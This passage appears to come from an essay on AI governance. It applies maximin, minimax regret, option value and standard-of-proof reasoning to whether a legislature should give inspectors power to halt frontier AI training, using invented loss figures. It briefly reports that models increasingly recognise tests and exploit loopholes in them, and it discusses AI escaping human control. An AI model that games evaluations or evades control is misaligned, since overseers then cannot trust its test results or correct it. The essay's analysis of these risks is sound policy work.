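Gardiner derives a four-part test from this. Maximin is reasonable if the probabilities are unknown or extremely insecure, the decision-makers care little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the alternatives it rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Buying insurance is his everyday example.

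Both dangers meet the condition about probabilities, since nobody has reliable estimates for either. Both also count as realistic, at least for a legislature that accepts a plausible mechanism whose early steps have already happened as sufficient evidence. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster thinks writers on precaution all seem to agree that a danger must be realistic, though they disagree about most other things.

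The condition about small gains is harder to meet, though it is easy to defend for climate policy. Gardiner (2004) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who put the cost of cutting emissions at 2% of national income forever. At that cost, Americans' income per head would double by 2062 instead of 2060. Temporarily halting a training run looks similar because it mostly delays useful products, but the delay would not be small for a patient waiting for a medicine that AI might help discover.

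But a legislature that grants the power gives up some of its protection against despotism, which matters more than the delay. If it withholds the power, it gives up some of its protection against AI. Everyone cares a good deal about both protections. The condition also presupposes an acceptable minimum. The encyclopedia notes that Gardiner's requirement about unacceptable outcomes makes sense only if the option that maximin selects has an acceptable worst case.

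Withholding the powers could lead to an AI catastrophe, and granting them could entrench despotism. Whichever option the legislature rejects, it can point to an unacceptable outcome of that option, so Gardiner's condition is met either way and cannot separate the two. This is especially awkward for anyone who wants to use Rawls's conditions in favour of the agency, because Rawls feared that utilitarianism might justify serious infringements of some people's liberty for the sake of greater benefits to society.

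Jonathan Aldred takes the condition about gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. That is a good reason to give up a profit to avoid a catastrophe. But this reading, too, gives no guidance when every option could lead to such an outcome.

Peterson, who later argued that precaution is incoherent, proposed in 2003 that people should rule out any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some fixed level. If allowing frontier AI and granting the powers to control it both risk catastrophes below that level, the rule excludes both and leaves the legislature no option. If the level lies between the two catastrophes, the rule excludes only the option that risks the worse one, so setting the level there means deciding which catastrophe is worse.

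Steigleder and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about climate change. They examine an argument by the philosopher Henry Shue, who compares an ambitious policy of cutting emissions, with acceptable costs, to an unambitious one that risks the end of civilisation. They reply that this makes the choice look as clear as the one in Rawls's thought experiment, which has one kind of chooser and two well-defined options. But climate policy involves many governments in different situations, nobody knows in enough detail what a world energy system without carbon would look like, and the measures to cut emissions may carry catastrophic risks of their own. Steigleder and colleagues suspect that the appeal to catastrophe is popular because it seems to avoid the difficult ethics of comparing risks.

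Their objection about the choosers applies to the stop-and-inspect power too. The legislature votes on the statute, but later ministers decide how to use it, and people not yet born will live with the result. Granting the power could therefore lead to many different futures, some with careful inspectors and some with a minister who wants to silence his opponents.

*There is no core to precaution (2009)* makes a more basic challenge, denying that Gardiner's principle captures our intuitions about clear cases of precaution. It argues that a handful of navigation practices together capture them better, and that these practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong. This is a reasonable warning against expecting one formula to cover everything. But a legislature still has to vote on whether inspectors can halt a run, and a collection of good practices does not determine how it should vote.

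### A table of invented losses

If both worst cases are unacceptable, maximin can still rank the options, provided someone says which worst case is worse. The losses below are invented, and D stands for the harm of despotism.

| State of the world | Loss if the legislature withholds the power | Loss if it grants the power |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 100 | 20 |
| AI is benign and ministers abuse the power | 0 | D |

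The power reduces the damage from dangerous AI from 100 to 20. For any value of D, withholding the power has a worst loss of 100 and a largest regret of 80, the damage the power would have prevented. The worst loss and largest regret of granting it depend on D.

| D | Worst loss from granting | Choice under maximin | Largest regret from granting | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
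| 70 | 70 | Grant | 70 | Grant |
| 100 | 100 | Tie | 100 | Withhold |
| 130 | 130 | Withhold | 130 | Withhold |

Maximin favours withholding the power when D exceeds 100, and minimax regret favours withholding it when D exceeds 80, so the rules disagree when D is between 80 and 100. Minimax regret is less favourable to the agency because it compares the loss from despotism with the 80 that the power saves, while maximin compares it with the full loss of 100.

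Maximin can therefore favour an agency that is almost useless. Suppose inspectors reduced the loss from dangerous AI only from 100 to 99, and D were also 99. Granting the powers would have a worst loss of 99, against 100 for withholding them, so maximin would favour granting them, even though this would reduce the loss by 1 in one state of the world and increase it by 99 in the other. Minimax regret would favour withholding them, since the largest regret would be 99 from granting and 1 from withholding.

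Neither rule favors a measure that makes a danger less likely but still possible. A requirement that a court renew each halt order might make despotism much less likely, but if despotism remained possible and equally bad, D would stay the same, and so would the choice. A legislature that followed maximin would therefore have no reason to prefer the power with safeguards to the same power without them. That is a serious defect in a rule for designing institutions, because most constitutional safeguards make abuse less likely without making it impossible.

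Legislators could also change the result by adding a state of the world. Suppose that AI is dangerous, the inspectors miss the danger, and the agency's cost of 5 brings no benefit. Withholding the power then loses 100 and granting it loses 105. As with the dying lake, maximin now favours doing nothing, even if D is only 70. Suppose instead that refusing the power leads to harsh emergency rule after an AI accident, so that the legislature suffers both catastrophes and withholding loses 100 + D. If the failed inspections are left out, maximin favours granting the power however bad despotism is. Both scenarios are plausible, and adding either one can determine maximin's choice without anyone ranking the two catastrophes.

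Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding an option the rule rejects can change its choice among the others. Let D be 90, so that the largest regret is 80 for withholding and 90 for granting, and the rule favours withholding. Now a legislator proposes that the state take over all frontier AI, which would lose only 5 if AI is dangerous but 150 if AI is benign and ministers abuse their position. Against this new best result of 5, withholding has a regret of 95, while granting still has 90 and the takeover has 150. The rule now favours granting the stop-and-inspect power, so a lobbyist could change the choice by proposing a measure that the rule rejects.

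Critics of maximin most often complain that it ignores whatever people know about probabilities. Suppose D is 70 and legislators learn that there is a 10% chance of dangerous AI and a 90% chance of benign AI with abuse. Withholding would then lose 10 on average and granting would lose 65, yet maximin would still favour granting. A defender could answer that Gardiner's conditions rule out maximin once such figures exist, but real evidence usually falls somewhere between good figures and none.

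Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case. Ambiguity-aversion is the idea that people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Risk-avoidance gives bad outcomes extra weight because they are bad, so it can still apply once good estimates are available. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, and shows how to give the worst case more attention without ignoring other outcomes.

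A simple way to do this is to average the worst loss and the expected loss. In this case, withholding would score 55, halfway between 100 and 10, and granting would score 67.5, halfway between 70 and 65. The legislature should then withhold the power, since that has the lower score. Someone more averse to risk would put more weight on the worst loss and might grant it. This method is more sensible than pure maximin, but it requires a probability, a degree of risk aversion and a value for D, and the legislature has agreed on none of them.

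### Whether tyranny could be worse than extinction

Those who put D below 100 usually argue that people living under a despot, or their descendants, may one day be free, whereas extinction ends every chance of improvement. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the classic argument for treating extinction as a special case. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

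Parfit's argument relies on the lost future being good. If humanity would have spent the billion years under a despot, losing them would not obviously be bad, and the despotism would be worse for lasting so long. A long future therefore raises the stakes of both extinction and despotism.

The blogger thedavidsj argues for the opposite ranking in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. He argues that strict control over the world's supply of AI chips would give great power to whoever ran it, and that a government could use that power to make its rule permanent, especially when democracies are already weakening. He writes that such a future "could plausibly be worse than no future at all", since people might suffer enormously and lose most of their freedom. He thinks such measures probably create significantly greater risks than the ones they are meant to prevent.

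His argument about power is more detailed than his argument about value. Supporters of chip controls often compare them with controls on uranium. He replies that uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can control it without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses. He says he spent months looking for a technical way to detect the excessively dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else, and concluded that there was probably none. By his own account, he is an expert on the computing involved and played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls.

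The stop-and-inspect power is much narrower than the regime he describes because it does not restrict the sale or ordinary use of chips. He also accepts some export controls and rules requiring sellers to identify their customers. But inspectors looking for a training run in a large data centre might see many other customers' work. His objection applies to the agency to the extent that inspectors need to look at that work.

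thedavidsj shows that a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, but not that it would be. Most people who have lived under dictators have presumably preferred living to not existing, and many have had friendships, families and work they valued. A tyranny of that kind would be terrible but not worse than extinction. One that tortured much of its population, or kept people alive to make them suffer, might well be. D should therefore be a wide range.

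Others doubt that either catastrophe would last for ever. No dictatorship has, and the Soviet Union lasted about seventy years. Caplan, who guessed that the chance of a totalitarian world government was 5%, argued in the same chapter that totalitarian regimes had been vulnerable because the successors of Stalin and Mao were less committed to the system and because people could compare their lives with those in freer countries. The definition of entrenched despotism allows for such an end, since the rulers might still quarrel, lose a war or lose interest.

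Advanced AI could remove these ways out. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), argue that AI as capable as humans would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values exactly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years. Such a system would not be weakened by an ageing leader or a disappointing heir. They argue only that this would be feasible, and a regime would first have to control AI reliably, which people who fear AI catastrophe doubt anyone can do.

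An AI catastrophe might not be permanent either, because the term covers mass death as well as extinction and loss of control. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that the Black Death killed perhaps a quarter to a half of Europe's people and that European civilisation recovered. Survivors of an AI disaster might also rebuild, unless hostile AI systems remained to stop them. Ord nevertheless treats extinction and an unrecoverable dystopia as the same kind of catastrophe, since each would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

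Doubts about permanence change the choice only if they are stronger for one catastrophe than for the other. If they halved every loss in the table, both rules would favour the same options as before. A legislature that thought despots always fall eventually, but that a lost struggle with AI could never be reversed, would have reason to set D well below 80 and grant the power. History supports the belief about despots, but nobody has experience of losing a struggle with AI. Someone convinced that AI could lock a despotism in place might reasonably set D above 100.

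### Fat tails on both sides

Another argument for attending to extremes is that they can dominate the average when a quantity is fat-tailed, meaning that larger values become rare only slowly. Extreme values of a thin-tailed quantity, such as human height, become rare so quickly that they barely affect the average. Suppose instead that the chance of a loss of at least 10 is one in 10, of at least 100 is one in 100, of at least 1,000 is one in 1,000, and so on without end. Small losses are by far the most common, but each tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total is infinite.

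The economist Martin Weitzman applied this idea to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Data on how the climate responds to greenhouse gases are limited, and data on ordinary conditions are a poor guide to extreme ones. Weitzman showed that these gaps can leave a fat tail in the estimates. If each remaining unit of consumption also becomes steeply more valuable to people as they approach having nothing, the expected loss can become infinite, and society should in theory give up almost anything to avoid it. He called this the dismal theorem. His practical conclusion was that the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on how the analyst treats the most extreme outcomes, not that society should spend everything on the climate.

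Applied to AI, the argument would support the agency even if catastrophe seemed very unlikely. Past accidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, are weak evidence of how bad an accident with much more capable systems could be.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that costs and benefits cannot be balanced when an activity risks ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. No benefit makes up for losing everything, and someone who keeps taking a small chance of ruin will eventually suffer it. An activity with a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of ruin, for example, leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. Taleb and colleagues limit the principle to harm that could spread through a whole system and leave local harm, however severe, to ordinary risk management.

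That limit is a possible reason to favour the agency. A national stop-and-inspect power could ruin one country, but people elsewhere would still be free and might help. An AI system that escaped control could harm every country. This reasoning would count against a worldwide regime for AI chips, however, because nobody would be outside it. It is also weaker if the country holding the power is home to most frontier AI companies, since a despot there might use their systems to dominate the rest of the world.

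The risk from the agency accumulates over time, as the risk from AI does. A statute can last for generations, and each new government could misuse it. If each had a 1% chance of using the agency to establish a despotism, the chance that at least one of 50 governments would do so would be about 39%. Nobody knows the real figure, but legislators who count the danger from every future training run should also count the danger from every future government.

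Vermeule makes the general reply in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* that precautions can have fat tails too, citing the economists Gary Yohe and Richard Tol, who had responded to the dismal theorem. He finds the concern with rare political extremes, such as a sudden collapse into dictatorship, compelling in the abstract, but argues that it favours no particular constitution, because a structure built to prevent one remote disaster may create a remote chance of another. If the expected losses from withholding the power and from granting it are both infinite, subtracting one from the other gives no answer, so the legislature cannot use the theorem to choose.

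Worst-case planning can bring about the worst case it is meant to prevent. Vermeule imagines strong protection for free speech provoking a backlash that ends in censorship, and says that maximin is then "at odds with itself". He also reports an objection to Hume's advice to treat every official as a knave, which is that elaborate monitoring may deter public-spirited people, who dislike working under suspicion, and leave the posts to untrustworthy people. An agency that made its inspectors account for every conversation might then attract more of the kind of inspectors the legislature feared. Vermeule presents this as only one possible effect of monitoring, and a legislature could test for it at little expense by comparing who applies to closely watched agencies with who applies to others.

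## Waiting, acting early and keeping options open

Maximin and minimax regret both treat the vote on the agency as final. But a legislature can usually vote again, and by then it may know more. In the 1970s, economists used decisions about forests and wild land to work out how much it is worth to be able to decide again with more knowledge.

### The value of not deciding yet

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who does not know how much people will later value a forest might compare the value of the road with an average estimate of the forest's value. Henry proved that this leads planners to choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion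 about developing wild land.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a two-period version, which Fisher (1997) later set out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Suppose developed land will be worth 10 in the second period. Wild land will be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances, and everyone will learn which when that period starts. Wild land is worth 9 on average, so a planner who compares averages develops it at once. A planner who waits can develop the land if its wild value turns out to be 0 and leave it alone if it is 18, which gives 10 or 18, an average of 14. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 4, and the planner should wait unless early development brings in more than 4 extra during the first period.

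Option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, is in general

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

where P and D are here the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E is the average over everything the planner might learn. Fisher shows that it is never negative, because someone who picks the better option after learning the facts cannot do worse on average than someone who picks beforehand. Unlike the risk-avoidance that Buchak defends, it requires no special concern about bad outcomes. But it is worth something only if waiting teaches the planner something and the planner can still act on it.

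The advice to favour the flexible option is less reliable when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how large a data centre must be before inspectors may enter. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the advice holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

Sunstein made option value into a legal principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm but lack information about its size and likelihood should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This is more modest than the strong precautionary principle, because regulators only have to keep prevention possible and can ask whether the option is worth its price. For frontier AI, they might pay for trained inspectors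 now so that a halt order would work if the country needed one.

### Two choices that may be hard to undo

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did within hours of the June order. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, after its release. Nor can anyone recall a secret model that thieves have copied. A system that had escaped human control would be even harder to withdraw. Halting a training run is easier to undo because the company can resume it later, although it may have lost customers or its lead in the meantime.

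That comparison seems to favour the agency, but it leaves out the power that makes the halt possible. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like the harms it prevents, can be irreversible, as with equipment that has only one use. A legislature can repeal a statute, but ministers who have used the agency to intimidate their opponents may control the votes needed for repeal. Even after a repeal, the government would keep its list of data centres and its knowledge of who trains which AI systems. Sunstein's principle would have the legislature give something up to keep open the options of stopping dangerous AI and of living without the power, but protecting either option can weaken the other.

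### An example with two votes

The invented losses in the table can illustrate this. Suppose despotism causes a loss of 100, the same as dangerous AI without the power. With the power, dangerous AI causes a loss of 20. There is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous and a 50% chance that it is benign and ministers will abuse the power. If the legislature could vote only once, the average loss would be 60 if it granted the power and 50 if it withheld it.

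Now suppose that everyone learns the truth before any harm occurs, and the legislature may vote again. If it granted the power and AI proves benign, it manages to repeal the power with probability *r*. If it withheld the power and AI proves dangerous, it manages to enact it in time with probability *g*. The average loss is then 10 + 50(1 − *r*) from granting now and 10 + 40(1 − *g*) from withholding now. Granting is better when

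100(1 − *r*) < 80(1 − *g*).

With *g* at 0.5, the right-hand side is 40. If *r* is 0.9, the left-hand side is 10, so the legislature should grant the power. If *r* is 0.4, the left-hand side is 60, so the legislature should wait. Granting and waiting are equally good when *r* is 0.6.

The situation is different if harm can occur before the truth is known, because the second vote then comes too late for those already harmed.

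| What happens before the truth is known | *r* | *g* | Average loss if granted now | Average loss if withheld now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 15 | 30 | Grant |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 | 30 | Withhold |
| Dangerous AI does its damage | 0.4 | no use | 40 | 50 | Grant |
| Ministers entrench themselves | no use | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | Withhold |
| Either harm, whichever is real | no use | no use | 60 | 50 | Withhold |

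If one danger would arrive fast, that is a reason to guard against it first, but if both would, the legislature again has only a single vote. The legislature doesn't have to be sure about the timing. With *r* at 0.4 and *g* at 0.5, granting the powers becomes the better choice once dangerous AI is more likely than not to do its damage before anyone can identify it.

Here *r* is the chance of repeal when the government wants to keep the power in order to abuse it. That is surely lower than the chance of repealing an ordinary statute, so legislators who estimated *r* from their country's usual repeal rate would set it too high. The example also leaves out the possibility that AI is dangerous and ministers are abusive, in which case the legislature could learn the truth and still not know how to vote.

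It also assumes that the truth comes out whichever way the legislature votes. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, which happens as time passes, from learning by doing, which happens as a company scales up the technology. Learning by doing is risky because the company may not be able to reverse what it has done. They propose an adaptive speed limit, in which a regulator caps how far a company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee whatever the company privately knows, and for a range of companies that give too little weight to public harm or too much to private gain. Intuitively, such a company goes slower than the cap only when even the company finds waiting worthwhile, and then society gains from the delay too.

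They also prove that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to abandon. But they assume that the regulator shares the public's interests. To enforce a speed limit, an agency would have to see the scale of each training run and forbid the next step. That is close to the stop-and-inspect power, and Koh and Sanguanmoo do not model a regulator who wants it for reasons other than the public's interest. Legislators also learn about ministers mostly by doing, so if they never create an inspectorate, they will find out little about how ministers would treat one. This is an argument for starting with inspectors who cannot halt anything.

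### What "Radical Optionality" recommends

The fullest proposal for keeping options open in AI policy is *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two lawyers at the research organisation LawAI. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Their argument has four premises: AI may bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years; nobody knows what its capabilities, benefits and risks will be; its military importance means it will need some government oversight; and building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

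They reject leaving everything to the market because they think governments will have to intervene eventually, and an unprepared government will do so clumsily. They also reject strict rules now because governments are bad at predicting technology. For instance, a 1992 American law on home audio taping was soon obsolete because people bought personal computers. They answer the argument that no benefit can outweigh a possible extinction by saying that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so it is unclear that the risks are any more "infinite" than the benefits.

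Winter and Bullock's immediate proposals mostly concern information. They say companies should publish their safety policies and report more sensitive facts to a government agency in confidence. They consider this a light burden because a rule that the Biden administration proposed, and the government later dropped, would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Auditors should then check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether it follows them. Winter and Bullock also want the law to protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their employer has broken no law. They want agencies to share what they know with one another and with allied governments, and antitrust authorities to make clear that companies may exchange safety information.

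Other measures build government expertise and protect secrets. Congress should give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US body that tests models, a firm legal basis and more money. Governments should pay enough to attract experts and perhaps create a reserve corps to call on in an emergency. They should also write security standards for AI companies, because a government cannot control how people use a model that a foreign power has stolen.

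Winter and Bullock want rules that officials can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending under $6 million on the final training run for its base version. An agency could have changed the definition of a covered model much faster than a legislature. Winter and Bullock also oppose a federal ban on state AI laws unless a federal scheme replaces them. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so a mistaken ban would probably stay in force.

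Winter and Bullock would postpone detailed rules about how companies must build AI, as well as licensing schemes that require a company to prove its system safe first. They think an international ban on frontier development or a moratorium on data centres would be bad policy, but they accept that substantive regulation may become necessary if dire risks appear. They deliberately do not propose wider emergency authority for the executive. Earlier writers on AI policy wanted it because runaway AI and engineered pandemics call for quick action, but Winter and Bullock think the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how a government can abuse it.

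Under these recommendations, the agency in the example would start with reports, audits and staff, but would not yet have the power to halt a run. Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on this preparation, even if it had only a 5% chance of helping. In the two-vote example, the preparation is meant to raise *g*, which doesn't require knowing *r*. If it raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, the average loss from withholding the power would fall from 30 to 18, and granting the power at once would be better only if *r* were above 0.84.

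### Whether preparation is already a step toward the power

Winter and Bullock anticipate the objection that regulators with new tools will use them too readily, and the more serious one that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself. They answer that reports and whistleblower protections are not easily abused, that elected branches can supervise the agencies, and that many measures help a government protect its citizens more than they help it threaten them.

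This answer works well for some of their measures. Whistleblowers can expose a minister's pressure on a company as well as a company's recklessness, and anyone can read a published safety policy. Winter and Bullock also suggest a law that would let government officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. Such systems, if they existed, would be less useful to a would-be despot than obedient ones.

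It works less well for confidential reports. The abuse legislators fear begins with ministers learning which firms are training which models, and a reporting law gives them much of that information before anyone grants a power to halt. Security standards could have a similar effect if they included government clearances, since officials would then decide who may work on frontier AI. Supervision by elected branches is also weaker than it sounds, because Winter and Bullock count the White House as one of the supervisors in the United States, and its supervision adds nothing if the president is the person to fear.

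Preparation also cannot raise *g* only for good governments. Trained staff and a current register of companies let any government enact and use a halt power quickly, whether or not AI is dangerous. With the example's numbers, preparation that raises *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the expected loss by 12, so it is worthwhile unless it also adds more than 24 percentage points to the chance that ministers build a despotism when AI is benign. An annual report and a few hundred civil servants seem very unlikely to have so large an effect, but a permanent inspectorate inside the security services might. This risk is a good reason to choose carefully who receives the information. A company could send the report it gives the agency to a legislative committee and an independent testing body as well, so that ministers never know more than the people who oversee them.

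### The evidence dilemma and rules with triggers

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report draws on more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations. The dilemma is worse for a legislature considering the stop-and-inspect power, because the power itself could be catastrophic if entrenched.

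Evidence also depends on somebody collecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers in many countries agree on, asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers for this reason. If only companies hold the evidence, a legislature can wait for years and learn little, so waiting has almost no option value.

One option is to adopt if-then rules now, under which a measure takes effect only when a specified condition is met. Companies already make voluntary commitments of this type. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons, the company must add security, limits on use and real-time monitoring. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Several companies applied the stronger safeguards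 as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

A legislature could write the same structure into law, letting the agency inspect from the start but order a halt only after a model shows a listed capability. Suppose the trigger responds in time to 80% of dangerous systems and goes off wrongly in 10% of cases where AI is benign, and that after each false alarm ministers abuse the power and nobody can repeal it. The average loss is then 23, compared with 30 for withholding the power with *g* at 0.5, 40 for granting it outright with *r* at 0.4, and 15 for granting it outright with *r* at 0.9. Triggers are therefore most useful where legislators doubt that they could take a power back.

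It may not be possible to build a trigger that accurate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the thresholds in companies' frameworks as still largely qualitative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy a score of only 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers. One of those thresholds was a model being able to do all the work of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Reasonable people could disagree for months about whether a model had reached that point, and a minister who wanted a particular answer could probably find an expert to give it.

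Testing is getting harder as well. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability may go undetected. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests also miss failures nobody has anticipated, and prefers to base the trigger for a pause on the amount of computing used in training. That figure is objective, and an agency can check it before the model exists. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that any threshold imposes a sharp cutoff on a risk that varies continuously, and favours what people can measure over what matters. DeepSeek's cheap model shows how quickly a threshold based on cost or computing can go out of date.

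Size can be the trigger for inspecting a data centre, where a mistake does little harm, and measured capability the trigger for ordering a halt. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a similar gap within a government-run project, where the duty to report a capability would start well below the level that triggers a pause. The gap gives outsiders time to repeat the tests before a halt becomes lawful. Someone must still declare that the model has crossed the line, which is Hamilton's question about who judges the danger.

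### How long a legislature can wait

All of this assumes that there is time for a second vote. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. They thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would stall, continue or speed up dramatically, and judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Progress does not appear to have stalled since then. By April, Winter and Bullock were citing reports that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, within six months of the publication of Bengio and colleagues' report.

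Governments act at different speeds. The US government took a model off the market in a day, but Anthropic's lawsuits over its March designation were still running in November. Winter and Bullock think it takes years to recruit experts and arrange secure testing. Gan, following a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumes that AI would go from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts in 18 months at full speed. In his scenario, the regulator may delay each step by at most 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the company. If these assumptions are roughly right, a legislature that begins when AI automates programming and needs two years to create a working inspectorate will finish after the critical period, unless it has also slowed the companies down. Its *g* would be near zero, however quickly it could pass the statute.

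Waiting may also be less informative than it appears. In most of the cases Gan tests, a regulator loses little by fixing the share of computing for safety research before knowing how well that research works. The exception is when safety work also makes AI more capable, since learning how much it does so changes which rules are workable. His result covers only how to divide computing power, so it doesn't show how a government would behave if it could order a halt.

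There is therefore little reason to delay the inspectors, at least in a country that can keep their reports out of ministers' sole control. Whether to delay the halt order depends more on the country than on the speed of AI progress. With *g* at zero, the example favours granting the power only if *r* is above 0.2. A legislature that expects future ministers to ignore the courts may put *r* below 0.2, in which case even very fast progress does not justify granting the power immediately. Fast progress could also lower *r*, since ministers with more capable AI would depend less on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.

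## Who must prove what, and how strongly

A legislature may have to vote before anyone knows how dangerous frontier AI is, even after years of preparation. Supporters and opponents of the agency will disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough, but neither side's claim means much until someone says how strong the evidence has to be. That depends on how much harm would come from wrongly creating the agency and from wrongly rejecting it.

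### Deriving the standard from the costs of error

Let *p* be the probability that AI is dangerous. If the legislature grants the stop-and-inspect power and AI turns out to be benign, it pays a cost F. If it withholds the power and AI turns out to be dangerous, it pays a cost M. The expected cost of granting is (1 − *p*)F and the expected cost of withholding is *p*M, so the legislature should grant the power when

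*p* > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the standard of proof. The legal scholar John Kaplan derived much the same rule for trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968).

In the running example, dangerous AI causes a loss of 100 without the power and 20 with it, so M is 80. If ministers are certain to abuse a power that nobody needed, and the resulting despotism also causes a loss of 100, then F is 100. The threshold is 100/180, or about 56%, so supporters would have to show that AI is more likely than not to be dangerous.

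Suppose that ministers would abuse a needless power only one time in ten. F falls to 10, and the threshold falls to 10/90, or about 11%. The legislators have the same test results, incidents and forecasts as before, but evidence that was much too weak may now be enough, because the proof they need about AI depends on how likely they think abuse is.

Two legislators can therefore agree about AI and still vote differently because they trust ministers to different degrees. Supporters may persuade a sceptic more easily with a stronger court check than with another alarming test result. The experts' 12% forecast in the 2022 tournament would narrowly pass a threshold of 11%, but the superforecasters' 2.13% would pass only if the chance of abuse were below about 1.7%. Those forecasts covered only mass death, so the comparison is rough.

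The calculation so far includes abuse by ministers only when AI is benign. But a real danger would hardly deter a minister who wants to stay in office for ever, and it would give him a better excuse. Suppose the chance of abuse is *a* whether or not AI is dangerous. F is then 100*a*, and M shrinks to 80 − 100*a*, because the expected loss from despotism must be subtracted from what the inspectors save. F and M always add up to 80, so the threshold is 1.25*a*.

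| Chance of abuse | Threshold if abuse happens only when AI is benign | Threshold if abuse is equally likely either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.25% |
| 10% | 11% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 38% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 56% | No evidence is enough |

The two versions have nearly the same implications when abuse is unlikely, but very different ones when it is likely. Under the second, a country whose ministers would almost certainly turn the agency into a despotism should refuse the power even if it is sure that AI is dangerous, because the ministers would do more harm than the inspectors would prevent.

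Doubt about the inspectors' competence also raises the threshold. If the inspectors could reduce the loss from dangerous AI only from 100 to 60, M would be 40, and with F at 10 the legislature would need a probability above 20%. This doubt is reasonable, because OpenAI's own staff failed to connect the warning signs before the July attack on Hugging Face.

The formula gives each measure its own standard of proof. In the earlier invented figures, narrow verification slightly lowered the chance of despotism, and a measure that does no harm when it proves needless requires no proof of danger, but a halt order requires more. American police law also raises the standard as the intrusion grows. An officer may stop someone briefly on reasonable suspicion but needs probable cause for an arrest, and the prosecutor needs proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction. Similarly, the agency might be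 allowed to halt a run for a few days on reasonable suspicion, but have to persuade a judge that danger is more likely than not before extending the halt for months. The law would have to count repeated short halts together, or an agency could ruin a company a few days at a time without meeting the higher standard.

None of this gives a value for *p*, and nobody has a good one. But legislators only need to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold. If all credible estimates fell between 20% and 40%, they would all be above a threshold of 11% and below one of 56%, so the exact figure would not matter. If the estimates ran from 5% to 30% and the threshold was 11%, the formula would not settle the vote, and the outcome would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

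### The reasonable-doubt rule

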